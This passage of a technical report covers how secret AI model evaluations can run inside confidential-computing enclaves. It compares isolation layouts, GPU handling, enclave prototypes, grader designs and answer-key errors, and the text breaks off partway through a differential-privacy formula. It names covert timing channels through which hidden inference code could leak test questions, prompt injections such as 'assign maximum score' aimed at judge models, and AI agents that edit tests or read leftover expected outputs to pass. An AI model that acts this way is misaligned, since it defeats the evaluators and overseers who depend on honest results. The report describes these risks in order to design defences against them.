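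Programs in one virtual machine usually share an operating system. If the inference code exploits a flaw in that system, it may escape its sandbox and read the grader's memory. Some processors offer stronger separation by dividing a confidential virtual machine into layers with different privileges. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi et al., 2026) describes a small program, called a monitor, that runs in the most privileged layer, isolates the other layers and controls their contact with the host. The parties then have to trust the monitor but not the operating system.

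Veil, a 2023 system, uses AMD's version of these layers to create nested enclaves, which are protected areas inside a virtual machine whose contents the machine's own operating system can't read. Schambach and colleagues add that such systems can attest the protected program separately from the virtual machine.

A nested enclave would protect the evaluator's grader even if the owner's code took over the operating system. But it wouldn't stop the grader from putting stolen information in its own output. To prevent that, the monitor or a sandbox has to restrict the grader as well.

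Intel's chips also limit the number of layers to one monitor and three compartments, which is just enough for the model server, the grader and the release gate. Al Sadi and colleagues also criticise existing monitors for building in fixed rules, so two parties can't easily write their own, such as "the model server may send data only to the grader".

### Two virtual machines

The owner and the evaluator can instead use separate virtual machines on the same computer. The evaluator's machine holds the harness and sends the questions to the owner's machine over an attested channel. The processor prevents either machine from reading the other's memory, so the inference code can't find the answer key or change the scores.

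Separating the model server from the test harness protects the answer key better than it protects the questions. The model owner's machine has to decrypt the questions, and it normally has its own connection to the host. The hardware doesn't restrict what software in the machine sends over that connection. The evaluator therefore has to trust everything in the owner's machine or insist on a sandbox inside it.

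Al Sadi and colleagues built MICA to close this gap. It extends the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. Each party writes a policy stating which other machines its own machine may exchange data with, and what those machines may do with their connections. The firmware lets two machines communicate only if their policies are compatible. The evaluator could require that the owner's machine communicate only with the harness, and would then know, without reading the owner's code, that the code can't send the questions elsewhere.

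MICA enlarged the trusted computing base by 7%. Virtual machines took 2% to 4% longer to start, loading a policy took about 1.5 seconds, and attesting a group took 0.25 seconds for two machines and 0.6 seconds for three. These are short delays for a test that runs for an hour. The machines exchange data through protected memory that the host can't read, so messages arrived up to 14.5 times faster than encrypted messages sent through the host's memory. The prototype doesn't prevent leaks through timing and works only on Arm, and the team has left support for Intel's chips to future work.

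### Comparing the three layouts

For the 400 questions, the layouts differ most in the software that both parties have to trust.

| | Sandboxed programs in one virtual machine | Privilege layers in one virtual machine | Two virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted software, besides the chip's own | The operating system and the sandbox | The monitor | Everything in the machine that receives the secret, unless firmware such as MICA restricts it |
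| How questions and answers cross | The sandbox copies them from one program to the other | Through memory that the monitor opens to both layers | In encrypted messages through the host, or in protected memory with MICA |
| What the host can observe | When the processors and the GPU are busy | The same | The same, plus the time and length of each message if it goes through the host |
| What the hidden programs can observe | When each message arrives, and the load on shared processors | The same | The same, though separate processor cores would reduce the second |

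Encryption hides the text of a question but not its approximate length. If the owner runs the machine and suspects that the questions come from a known set, it can compare the lengths of the 400 questions, in order, with the lengths in that set. The harness can prevent this by padding every question and answer to the same size. At 4,000 characters each, they total only about three megabytes.

Hiding the timing of answers takes longer. If each answer takes between 1 and 30 seconds and the host can see the second in which it passes between the machines, the hidden inference code can signal up to log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, per answer. Over 400 answers, that is up to 1,963 bits, enough to leak about 245 characters of a question.

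The harness can reduce this by having the model's machine hold each answer until the next ten-second mark, which leaves three possible times. The capacity falls to 634 bits, or about 79 characters, and the run takes about 33 minutes longer. If every answer crosses exactly 30 seconds after its question, the timing carries no information, and the test takes three hours and 20 minutes. The fixed 30-second delay would apply Lampson's masking rule, and the ten-second marks would apply his less demanding method of limiting capacity.

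Public code has to enforce the holding rule, because hidden code could ignore it. The host could also still watch the processors and the GPU, though this matters much less if the host is independent.

### Who holds the GPU

Large models need a GPU, which most of these designs don't accommodate well. A virtual machine controls its GPU through a driver, a piece of software in its operating system. The weights, the questions and the partial answers are in the GPU's memory, so any program with unrestricted access to the driver may be able to read them.

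If the model server and the grader run as sandboxed programs, the sandbox has to give the server access to the GPU driver and deny it to the grader. If privilege layers separate them, the driver needs its own compartment or a place beside the model server. Schambach and colleagues note that earlier systems such as Veil attest only the processor's side. Using two virtual machines is the simplest arrangement, provided the evaluator's machine checks that the GPU attached to the owner's machine is genuine and in confidential mode. The host can assign the GPU to the owner's machine alone, since a grader that only compares answer letters doesn't need one.

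Confining code that runs on the GPU is harder. Ryoan, Chiron and 2cVM restrict only programs on the CPU. MICA avoids the problem by restricting the whole virtual machine, regardless of what runs inside it.

Schambach and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slows a language model with eight billion parameters, running on an NVIDIA H200 and a processor using Intel TDX. The confidential mode of the processor and GPU reduced throughput by 62.8% when the server handled one request at a time, and by 35.0% when it handled 64 together. The H200 encrypts all traffic with the processor and passes it through memory outside the enclave, and these extra copies reduce throughput less when the GPU has more work per transfer. Their own safeguard against administrators had no measurable effect on speed.

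This conflicts with the earlier safeguard of running hidden code afresh for each question, because a server that handles 64 questions together gives the hidden code all 64 at once. Handling them one at a time is safer but causes the largest slowdown. If an unprotected server produces 50 tokens a second for a single question, the protected one would produce about 19, and 400 answers of 200 tokens would take 72 minutes instead of 27. For a test of this size, the extra 45 minutes seem worth it.

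Public code must also clear the server's GPU memory after each question, leaving only the model's weights. While the model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier word in the key-value cache, which therefore holds a processed form of the question. In the H200 tests, the server was set to use 95% of the free GPU memory for this cache.

Shutting down the virtual machine at the end of the run does not erase data in the GPU's memory. The GPU protects that memory by blocking outside access, not by encrypting it with a key that the chip can discard. The next user of the card could find the weights or cache unless something erases them. Schambach and colleagues tested speed and attestation, but not whether data remains in the GPU's memory between programs. The approved code should therefore overwrite this memory before shutting down. If the host stops the machine first,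 both parties depend on the GPU's firmware to clear the memory before anyone else uses the card.

Some graders also need a GPU, because they use a second language model to judge written answers. The parties can rent another GPU or use the same one in turn:

1. The owner's model answers all 400 questions in one virtual machine.
2. Public code in that machine encrypts the answers for a second virtual machine, whose report it has checked, and clears the GPU.
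3. The host shuts down the first machine and assigns the GPU to the second.
4. The second machine loads the grading model and the evaluator's answer key, and marks the answers.

The inference code has stopped running by the time the answer key arrives, so it can't read the key or alter the grades even if it escapes its sandbox. The grading code never shares a machine with the weights. The inference machine sends the model's answers to the grading machine in a single padded file, so the host doesn't see a separate message for each question. The inference machine still needs a sandbox or restricted channels to keep the questions from leaking. Finishing inference before grading starts works only if the questions are fixed in advance, which rules out tests in which the next question depends on the model's last answer.

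## Prototypes that run and grade secret tests inside enclaves

At least three teams have built systems that test language models inside enclaves. Their measurements suggest that confidential hardware is fast enough for most tests if the enclave includes a GPU. There is much less evidence that a grader scores answers correctly when few people can check its work.

### TRUCE and its five trust arrangements

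Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India published the earliest of the three systems, TRUCE, in 2024. It offers five ways to run a test, and the model owner and the evaluator choose one based on whom they trust.

| Arrangement | Whom the parties have to trust | Who sees the other side's secret |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends its questions to the owner's API | The owner | The owner sees the questions |
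| The evaluator runs an open-weight model itself | The evaluator, to run the test correctly | Nobody, since the weights are public |
| A third party runs the model on the questions | The third party | The third party sees both |
| An enclave runs the model on the questions | The chip maker and the approved code | Nobody |
| Both sides compute the answers jointly on scrambled data | The cryptography and, in the fastest versions, both sides to follow the protocol | Nobody, but the evaluator has to know the model's architecture |

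The last arrangement uses secure multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange random-looking messages and learn only the final result. The team timed the last three arrangements on Azure machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

| Model | Time per test item with a trusted third party | In an enclave | With cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, a small text classifier | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s (18% more) | 1.32 s |
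| Airavata, a Hindi language model | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s (2% more) | 12.2 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s (1% more) | 12.3 s |

At these speeds, Llama-2-7B would answer 400 questions in about 21 seconds in an enclave. With cryptography, it would take 82 minutes, and the two computers would exchange about 15 terabytes of data. That is tolerable for one small model and one short test, but a frontier model is about a hundred times larger.

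The 1% slowdown looks far too low next to the 35% to 63% that the ENCLAVEX team measured on an H200. Rajore and colleagues timed ten samples of 100 tokens each. A single H100 can't generate 100 tokens in a twentieth of a second with a model of this size, so the model probably only read the text in one pass. McCann-Sayles and Verma explain that confidential mode doesn't slow the GPU's arithmetic but does slow data transfers between the GPU and the CPU, which a model needs for every token it generates. The TRUCE figure therefore applies better to tests with one-word answers than to tests that ask for an essay or a program.

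### Attestable Audits: goals and protocols

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, set six goals for their system:

- Model verifiability: the signed report contains hashes of the model's weights and code.
- Audit verifiability: each result belongs to an approved version of the test.
- Confidentiality: the weights and the test data stay secret.
- Transparency: anyone can look up the hashes of the software, the model and the test, and repeat the build.
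- Statelessness: nothing from one session survives into the next.
- Output verifiability: customers can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The team assumes that one attacker controls the network and another has physical or administrator access to the machine and can copy its memory or restore old versions of it. It excludes attacks that only stop the service, so the design offers no protection against an owner who cuts the power to stop a bad run. None of the six goals concerns whether the marks are correct.

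The preparation protocol exists because a model may be too big for the enclave that tests it. The owner sends the full model M to a first enclave, which quantizes it, meaning that it stores each weight with fewer bits. This yields a smaller model M_q, and the enclave signs both hashes:

A₀ = Attest(H(M), H(M_q))

A regulator who trusts the enclave can then accept M_q as a compressed copy of M. Schnabl and colleagues also want the owner to be able to use M in its product while presenting the test of M_q as a valid approximation of a test of M. But the signature proves only where M_q came from, not that the two models behave alike.

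In the audit protocol, the evaluator and a regulator first agree on the test code and data, so the regulator sees the questions. The model owner sees only a hash.

Regulators can also find out that a test was poor from the signed records that customers receive under the inference protocol. If a model with a low toxicity score insults a customer, the customer can show the regulator a record that the model's owner can't dismiss as a forgery.

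### Attestable Audits: scores and costs

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions. For XSum, the model writes short summaries of news articles, and a program scores their similarity to reference summaries. ToxicChat contains real users' messages, some written to provoke a toxic reply, and a small classifier flags toxic replies.

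They repeated the tests without an enclave on the same number of processor cores, on twice as many cores at the same price as the enclave machine, and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU with the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
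| ToxicChat, toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself reduced speed by only 10%, but it more than doubled the price because a Nitro enclave needs a larger rented machine, part of which stays reserved for the host. Running without a GPU raised the price far more. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio matches the CPU run without an enclave. Based on the figures in their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

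For 400 answers of 200 tokens each, the enclave would take about 12 hours and cost $4.64, compared with under seven minutes and ten cents on the GPU. Few evaluators would mind the price, but taking 12 hours with a model this small rules the method out for large ones. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. The later H200 measurements suggest this estimate was too high.

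The enclave's MMLU score lies between the two scores from the ordinary processors, so nothing suggests that the enclave changed the results. The three runs used the same compressed model, but their scores differed by up to four percentage points. The team attributes this to random sampling, although its settings list a fixed random seed. The machines used different numbers of cores, which can change how calculations are rounded and therefore which words a model chooses. A fixed seed may not be enough to stop an owner from gaining by repeated runs, so the policy should specify the hardware as well.

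The uncompressed model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the compressed one in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and a different limit on text length. In a test for a dangerous ability, such a gap would make the deployed model look safer than it is. On ToxicChat, the rates of 2.4% and 2.6% are 12 and 13 toxic replies out of 500, too few to show any difference.

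The team also suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. This makes scores harder to forge, but it gives attackers more places to steal the weights and the questions, since compromising one chip is enough to expose both.

### Letting evaluators look inside the model

Some evaluators want more than the model's answers. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank whose design lets evaluators capture activations, also wants them to be able to:

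- steer the model, by changing its activations during a run and watching how its behaviour changes
- see which of its specialised sub-networks handle which words
- compute input gradients, which show how much the output would shift if each number in the input changed slightly

McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a 2026 prototype of this design on their company's enclaves. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs with vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% in this set-up, mostly because vllm-lens makes the processor send instructions to the GPU one at a time.

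This kind of access needs much stricter limits on what leaves than a score does. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,000 numbers of two bytes for every token. Over 400 answers of 200 tokens, the activations come to about 102 gigabytes, which is most of the size of a 70-billion-parameter model's weights. Gradients can be worse. If one layer computes y = Wx, where W is its table of weights, then

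∂yᵢ/∂x = (Wᵢ₁, Wᵢ₂, …, Wᵢₙ)

which is row i of the table. An evaluator who could request the gradient of any internal value could copy that layer one row at a time.

Pour Demain's answer is a layer of controls that restrict which data the evaluator's code can reach, and that limit and monitor what it exports. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who sell the enclaves, say the prototype demonstrates this layer, but their post reports only speed tests and no attempt to get data past the controls. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a conference paper on a similar architecture, describes the confidential hardware as ready for production but the part built for evaluations as still needing implementation and testing. Until someone seriously attacks such controls, the owner would do better to let only finished statistics leave the enclave, such as the accuracy of a lie detector trained on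 the activations, and keep the activations themselves inside.

One server holds eight GPUs, but in *Double Blind Evals*, the 2026 paper on the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of frontier models with trillions of parameters to need clusters of many confidential machines with encrypted links between them. None of the three prototypes has used such a cluster.

### What each kind of grader needs

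The prototypes used simple grading methods, but a safety evaluator may need more complex ones. The choice of grader determines what the enclave must hold and how anyone would detect a mistake.

| Grader | What has to be inside the enclave | Who approves it | How an error could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer key and the rule that finds the answer in the model's text | Both sides read the rule, and the evaluator vouches for the key | Many unreadable answers, or several strong models that all reject the key's answer |
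| Hidden unit tests | The tests, the software they need and a sandbox for the model's code | Both sides read the program that runs the tests, but only the evaluator sees the tests | Somebody reads failed solutions next to the tests |
| Classifier | The classifier's weights and its threshold | Both sides, if the classifier is public | People label a sample of the same answers |
| Language model as judge | The judge's weights, the prompt and the marking guide | Both sides agree on the judge, and the evaluator writes the guide | People mark a sample, or the judge gives one answer two different marks |
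| Human graders | Only the program that encrypts the answers for them | The owner accepts named people as readers | Two graders disagree about one answer |

**Exact match** can understate a model's ability because it counts answers in the wrong format as wrong. In the Attestable Audits run, the compressed model's MMLU score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when the team excluded the answers its program could not read, about 52 of 500. A model that gives correct chemistry answers but doesn't reply with a single letter as instructed may still be dangerous. The release gate should report the number of unreadable answers next to the score, which adds fewer than nine bits to its output for a 400-question test.

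Hidden unit tests check whether a program that the model wrote does what the question asked. Running them brings a third untrusted program into the enclave, alongside the owner's and the evaluator's, and neither side has read it. If the solution runs in the same process as the tests, it can look up the expected results and return them. A safer harness runs each solution in its own sandbox, passes it only the inputs and compares the outputs somewhere the solution can't reach.

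**A classifier** makes errors at rates that people can estimate and then correct for. If it flags a share q of all answers, catches a share s of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the true share of harmful answers is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 2.4% of answers and catches half of the harmful ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about 2.9% of all answers are harmful. If it wrongly flags 2%, only about 0.8% are. When harmful answers are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can change the conclusion, so both sides need to measure that rate on harmless answers like those in the test.

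Schnabl and colleagues do not specify whether their toxicity classifier ran inside the enclave. If it ran outside, its operator could read the model's answers, and the enclave's signature would not cover the toxicity rate.

Using several graders can reduce errors. AILuminate, the benchmark in the Gemini pilot, was designed to be graded by an ensemble, a group of models whose verdicts a program combines into one. If three graders each err on 10% of answers and their errors are unrelated, the majority errs on 2.8%. Graders trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice. An ensemble also makes it harder for a dishonest grader to leak information through the marks. If five organisations each supply one secret grader and only the majority verdict leaves the enclave, one dishonest grader can change a mark only where the other four split evenly.

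**A language model as judge** can mark essays and explanations, usually by following a written marking guide called a rubric. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs such a system for public agencies that score research proposals. The agency hides the rubric so that applicants can't write to please it, much as an evaluator hides grading rules from a model owner. For every proposal the enclave signs a bundle of evidence:

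E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

The first four entries are hashes of the submitted file, its cleaned-up text, everything the judge read and what it wrote. M is the measurement of the judge and rubric, A the chip's report, τ a trusted timestamp and O the judge's output. An appeals board can use the bundle to check that the declared judge applied the declared rubric to the file the applicant sent. Bicakci adds that this doesn't make the judge unbiased or the rubric sensible. He reports no implementation.

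Bicakci's design also deals with prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions aimed at the model that reads it, perhaps in white text on a white page. The system strips out invisible characters, looks for phrases such as "assign maximum score" and records everything suspicious. In a model evaluation, the judge reads text from the model under test, and the model owner's hidden code could append such an instruction to every answer. Bicakci's system cleans the text outside the enclave, where the agency already has the proposals, but the answers in an evaluation are secret and have to be cleaned inside.

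The parties also have to decide whether the judge should be a public model. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post about auditing AI companies with an open-source language model in an enclave, favours a public judge, which both sides can inspect. But an owner could practise on its own copy, as with a public guardrail. A secret judge makes this harder, though the owner then has to accept grades from a model it can't examine. A public judge with a secret rubric is a reasonable compromise.

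The post also outlines an appeals process. A company that the judge wrongly flags usually has a further fact that would clear it. The company can submit that fact to the enclave, which judges the case again under prompts that both sides have signed. A public ledger lists every appeal, including rejected ones, so anyone can see if a company keeps rewording its submission until the judge accepts it.

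**Human graders** have to see the answers in readable form, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini pilot. The chip's signature then covers the answers but not the marks. Each grader can sign their marks together with a hash of the answers, and the enclave can check the signatures and add up the score. Bicakci leaves the final funding decision to people and has them log every disagreement with the judge, because a pattern of disagreements may reveal a flaw in the rubric.

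### When the answer key is wrong

All of these graders depend on someone having written correct answers, tests or rules. Two well-known benchmarks suggest that mistakes in these are a bigger problem than the occasional typo.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that engineers screened by hand, and it grades solutions with unit tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the news site The Decoder report that at least 59.4% of those problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model may therefore pass a faulty test because it remembers the expected solution, while a model that solves the problem in its own way fails.

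FrontierMath is closer to a secret test, because Epoch keeps most of its mathematics problems private. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Experts had written the problems, but secrecy had limited the number of people who could notice a mistake.

If the graders for 16% of the 400 secret questions rejected correct answers, a model that could solve 300 of them would score about 250. That would be unfair to the model's owner in a commercial benchmark and dangerous in a safety test, where a model that should cross a threshold might score below it.

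Errors can also raise a score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, advises evaluators to look for cheating. An AI agent asked to repair a program might edit the test instead, or find the expected output in a leftover file. An automatic grader counts both as successes. To see what happened, someone has to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did.

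A sealed run that releases only a score, such as "287 out of 400", would hide all of this, including a question that every strong model gets "wrong" and a program that prints the expected output without doing any calculation. Most of the harm comes from hiding the model's answers from the evaluator, which the protocol doesn't require. An evaluator who receives the marks and answers can check its answer key much as it would after an ordinary API test, though the model owner and the public still lose their chance to find errors. For tests with written answers or tool-using agents, releasing only the score seems a bad choice unless someone else reads the transcripts.

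### A calibration set that both sides see

The parties can test the grader on questions they are willing to reveal. The evaluator writes 440 questions and commits to all of them. Each side then contributes a random number it committed to earlier, and the two numbers together select 40 questions to disclose. This prevents the evaluator from picking its 40 best questions and the owner from steering the choice towards a topic it wants to learn about.

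Both sides then run the approved grader on prepared answers to the 40 questions. Some answers should be plainly right or wrong. Others should test the grader's weak points, for example a correct answer in an odd format, a correct program with an unusual approach, or a wrong answer containing an instruction to the judge to give full marks.

The owner can see errors that a signed score would not reveal. But even if all 40 questions are sound, up to about 7% of the rest (29 of 400) could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level. The calibration set is therefore better for detecting a bad grader than for confirming that every question is sound.

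### Sampled review by a cleared third party

A reviewer whom both sides accept can look at more questions without showing any of them to the owner. Rajore and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The evaluator commits to every question separately.
2. The reviewer picks κ questions at random.
3. The evaluator opens those commitments, and the reviewer checks each question and its answer.
4. If all of them are good, the reviewer approves the set.

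If at most a fraction a of the questions are good, the chance that all κ questions in the sample are good is at most about a^κ. For κ = 100 and a = 0.95, this is 0.006. The chance is slightly lower for a small set. If 20 of 400 questions are faulty, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them with probability about 0.003.

Rajore and colleagues also point out a trick, in which the evaluator shows the reviewer a good test set and loads a poor one into the enclave. The commitment t from the evaluation protocol prevents this if it covers the separate commitments:

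tᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

t = H(t₁ ‖ t₂ ‖ … ‖ t₄₀₀)

Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢ is its answer, and rᵢ is a separate salt for each pair that keeps the owner from confirming guesses. The reviewer checks the opened questions against the list of tᵢ, and the enclave recomputes t from the test set it actually uses.

The same reviewer can read transcripts, which contain both the secret questions and the secret model's behaviour. Passes and failures are best sampled separately, because cheating produces false passes and an over-strict key produces false failures. Suppose the model passed 287 questions and failed 113. If it cheated on 20 of the passes, a random sample of 40 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the key wrongly rejected 20 answers, a random sample of 15 failures gives about the same chance of finding one. The reviewer will probably find either problem, if it is that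 common, by reading 55 transcripts instead of 400.

Reading the passes also corrects a bias in appeals. A model owner will contest marks that hurt it but not undeserved passes, so a process that depends on complaints can only move the score in the owner's favour. In a test for a dangerous ability, the owner wants a low score, so it would contest the passes instead.

The policy should include a rule for handling faulty questions before the run starts. The simplest rule is to drop a faulty question for every model and rescale the score. If the evaluator decided question by question, it could adjust the result. If too many sampled questions are faulty, say more than 5%, the result should not count until someone has reviewed the whole set.

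Correcting an answer key need not require running the model again. The enclave can encrypt the transcripts under a key that the two sides hold in shares, and put the transcripts' hash in the signed report. A second enclave can later decrypt them with both shares, apply the corrected answer key and sign a new score. The arbiter can order this if one side objects. The drawback is that an attacker could steal the stored transcripts and try to decrypt them.

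### Disclosing the test later

The evaluator can also publish the questions, answers and salts after a fixed period, perhaps a year, when it has written a new set. Anyone can then recompute t, confirm that the signed score was based on these questions and look for mistakes. If the owner agrees to release the model's answers too, outsiders can regrade them.

An evaluator that knows its answer key will be published in a year has a good reason to check it now. But if readers find errors after publication, the correction may come too late, since the company will have launched its model long before. Published questions also can't be reused, and experts may have spent months writing them, so an evaluator might retire and publish a quarter of the set each year. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks should never be made public. A regulator or a cleared review panel can instead receive the full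 set of those questions and publish only the number of errors it finds.

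## Precedents in clinical validation, data clean rooms and warhead inspection

Hospitals, advertisers and arms inspectors, some of them for decades, have had to deal with organisations that are wary of taking part. A laboratory prototype can avoid this problem because one team can play both sides. These precedents provide little evidence about the strength of enclaves, but they show which approvals people insist on and which restrictions they later loosen.

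### Secret algorithms and patient records

A company has to test its diagnostic algorithm on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data. These hospitals can't simply hand over their records, and the company doesn't want to hand over its algorithm. Each hospital plays the evaluator's role, with scans as the questions and doctors' diagnoses as the answer key.

BeeKeeperAI, which arranges such tests, began at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *UCSF, Fortanix, Intel, and Microsoft Azure Utilize Privacy-Preserving Analytics to Accelerate AI* (Kurtzman, 2020) describes how the university and the three companies joined to build a platform that protects both the algorithm and the records. According to Fortanix (2020), the partners planned to start with simulated records and a proven algorithm that identifies trauma patients who need a blood transfusion, which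 would let them compare the results with a known standard. An evaluator could likewise rehearse with an open-weight model and a retired test before risking live secrets.

BeeKeeperAI became an independent company in 2022, according to UCSF. It says its product, EscrowAI, tests the algorithm in an enclave inside the hospital's own computing environment, which makes the hospital close to being the host. By the earlier reasoning, the model owner is the better host for a language model, because leaked weights can't become secret again. The same is true of patient records, so it makes sense that the hospital keeps them.

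The developer can't inspect the records to check whether they suit its algorithm. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) describes an arrangement in which the developer specifies what data the model needs, and the data steward, the organisation responsible for the records, attests that they meet the specification. The developer has to trust this attestation, just as a model owner has to trust an evaluator who vouches for the answer key.

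In a project for the drug company Novartis, BeeKeeperAI used an Intel SGX enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Before any data entered the enclave, BeeKeeperAI worked with UCSF's experts to select, standardise and encrypt the records, which included those of 28 children with a rare disease. Even an algorithm that recognised all 28 could miss up to about one in ten such children, at the usual 95% confidence level. An enclave can let a company use records that it could not otherwise use, but it can't make a small test set larger. BeeKeeperAI's own press releases show that a drug company and a hospital accepted the arrangement, but they are weak evidence that it would withstand an attack.

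*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues) describes such a test without an enclave, using cryptography between two computers to hide both the vendor's model and the patients' data. Imaging models tend to be far smaller than language models, so the overhead that rules this method out for a frontier model is more manageable.

### Who approves what in MedPerf

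MLCommons, the non-profit behind the AILuminate benchmark, also develops MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI. In MedPerf's original design, the model goes to the hospital, which runs it on its own machines and sends back only scores. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton et al., 2023) divides the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
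|---|---|
| The medical task, the labelling method and the scoring code | A benchmark committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patient groups |
| Whether the benchmark appears on the platform | MedPerf's administrator |
| Whether a model or a dataset joins the benchmark | The committee, after a compatibility test |
| Whether a model may run on a hospital's records | The hospital |
| Whether the scores leave the hospital | The hospital, after seeing them |
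| Who sees the combined results | The committee, though a model owner may get a say over wider sharing of its own results |

The platform has worked at a far larger scale than any enclave test of a language model. In the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours in scans, hospitals and research centres at 32 sites on six continents tested 41 models. The committee is probably the feature most worth copying. It writes the scoring code for everyone, so neither the model owner nor the hospital has to approve a secret grader written by the other.

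The hospital can withhold scores, which is the veto that the release policy for the 400 questions tried to exclude. This does less harm in medicine because the test doesn't grade the hospital. But a hospital with badly labelled scans may still want to withhold an odd result, and a model owner who is allowed to withhold results can publish only the flattering ones. An AI evaluation should not let either party withhold results, particularly when it tests for a dangerous ability.

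Users also told Karargyris and colleagues that the platform gave too little information about each dataset, so administrators had to inspect every pairing of model and dataset by hand. They also complained that sparse error logs made debugging harder. Both problems would arise in an enclave evaluation, where dataset details and error logs could reveal a secret.

Model owners had a more basic problem, because the hospital received a working copy of the model. Protection for models was still in development in 2023. MLCommons described an early step with Intel and the University of Notre Dame. The hospital puts its records into an SGX enclave with a policy on their use, and the enclave enforces the policy, so the hospital no longer has to handle every request itself.

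By August 2026, MedPerf also ran on Google's Confidential Space, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and a processor using Intel TDX. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that neither the participants nor Google can see the patient data or the model code during a test. The imaging models arrive encrypted, according to Trask and colleagues. Researchers in the FeTS project are using the system on private brain scans.

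Mitchell also reports that one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and only 63% at another. This shows how misleading a single secret test set can be, since a buyer who had seen only the 95% result would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy at the other institution. The figures come from the FeTS validation effort in general and don't compare the same test inside and outside an enclave, so they can't be used to tell whether the enclave affects accuracy.

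A 32-point gap could come from different patients, different scanners or faulty labels. In the original design, the hospital can look for the cause by comparing the model's predictions with its own scans. It can't do this if a sealed run releases only the accuracy, so the release policy should give the hospital the predictions, just as it should give the evaluator the model's answers.

### Three data clean rooms

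A data clean room is a service that lets companies analyse their combined data without handing it to each other. A newspaper and a grocery chain, for instance, can find out whether subscribers who saw an advertisement bought the product. Confidential Space and TikTok's ManaTEE use enclaves for this kind of work. Customers of AWS Clean Rooms rely on AWS to enforce their rules, and an enclave evaluation tries to avoid that trust in a cloud provider.

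| | Confidential Space | AWS Clean Rooms | ManaTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code approval | Each data owner sets conditions that the program must meet | Each data owner allows particular queries or the people who write them | Both sides agree on an evaluation script |
| Access to the data | A signed token from an attestation service, checked against every owner's conditions | AWS checks every owner's rules | The model owner loads the model into the enclave |
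| Limits on the output | Whatever the approved program enforces | Minimum group sizes, added noise, redaction and size limits | Whatever the agreed script enforces |

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes separate roles for the data owners, the program's author and the operator who runs it. The data owners first supply mock data, which the operator uses to test the program on a debug version of the system. The owners then tighten their conditions if necessary, and everyone approves the production version, which has no remote login, runs a single program and then stops.

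Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* leaves customers to review the program before they grant it access to their data, and to keep secrets out of the program's image, which anyone may be able to read. It warns that an operator can cut the machine's memory or disk space to provoke untested errors. In an evaluation, an owner who runs the machine could use this to cause a crash that looks accidental.

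The consultancy NCC Group spent 68 person-days examining the product for Google in 2022, before its release, and found no vulnerabilities in the parts it covered (Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki, 2022, *Confidential Space Security Review*). The review excluded side channels, physical access to the processor and attacks in which the program's author takes part, and it notes that a big portion of the security depends on the program's author and the data owner. In an evaluation, both the model owner and the evaluator may write part of the program, so the review leaves out the attack that matters most. It also covered AMD processors without GPUs, not the TDX and H100 combination in the Gemini test.

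In the example in Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space*, a company called Primus owns the model and writes the whole program, and another company, Secundus, runs the program on Secundus's own data. If Secundus were an evaluator with 400 secret questions, it would have to read all of Primus's code or find some other reason to trust the code.

### Adding noise to a score

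Google expects programs on Confidential Space to use differential privacy against a participant who submits skewed data to learn about someone else's. A program M has this property if, for any two test sets T and T′ that differ in one question and for any score s,

Pr[M(T) = s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(T′) = s]

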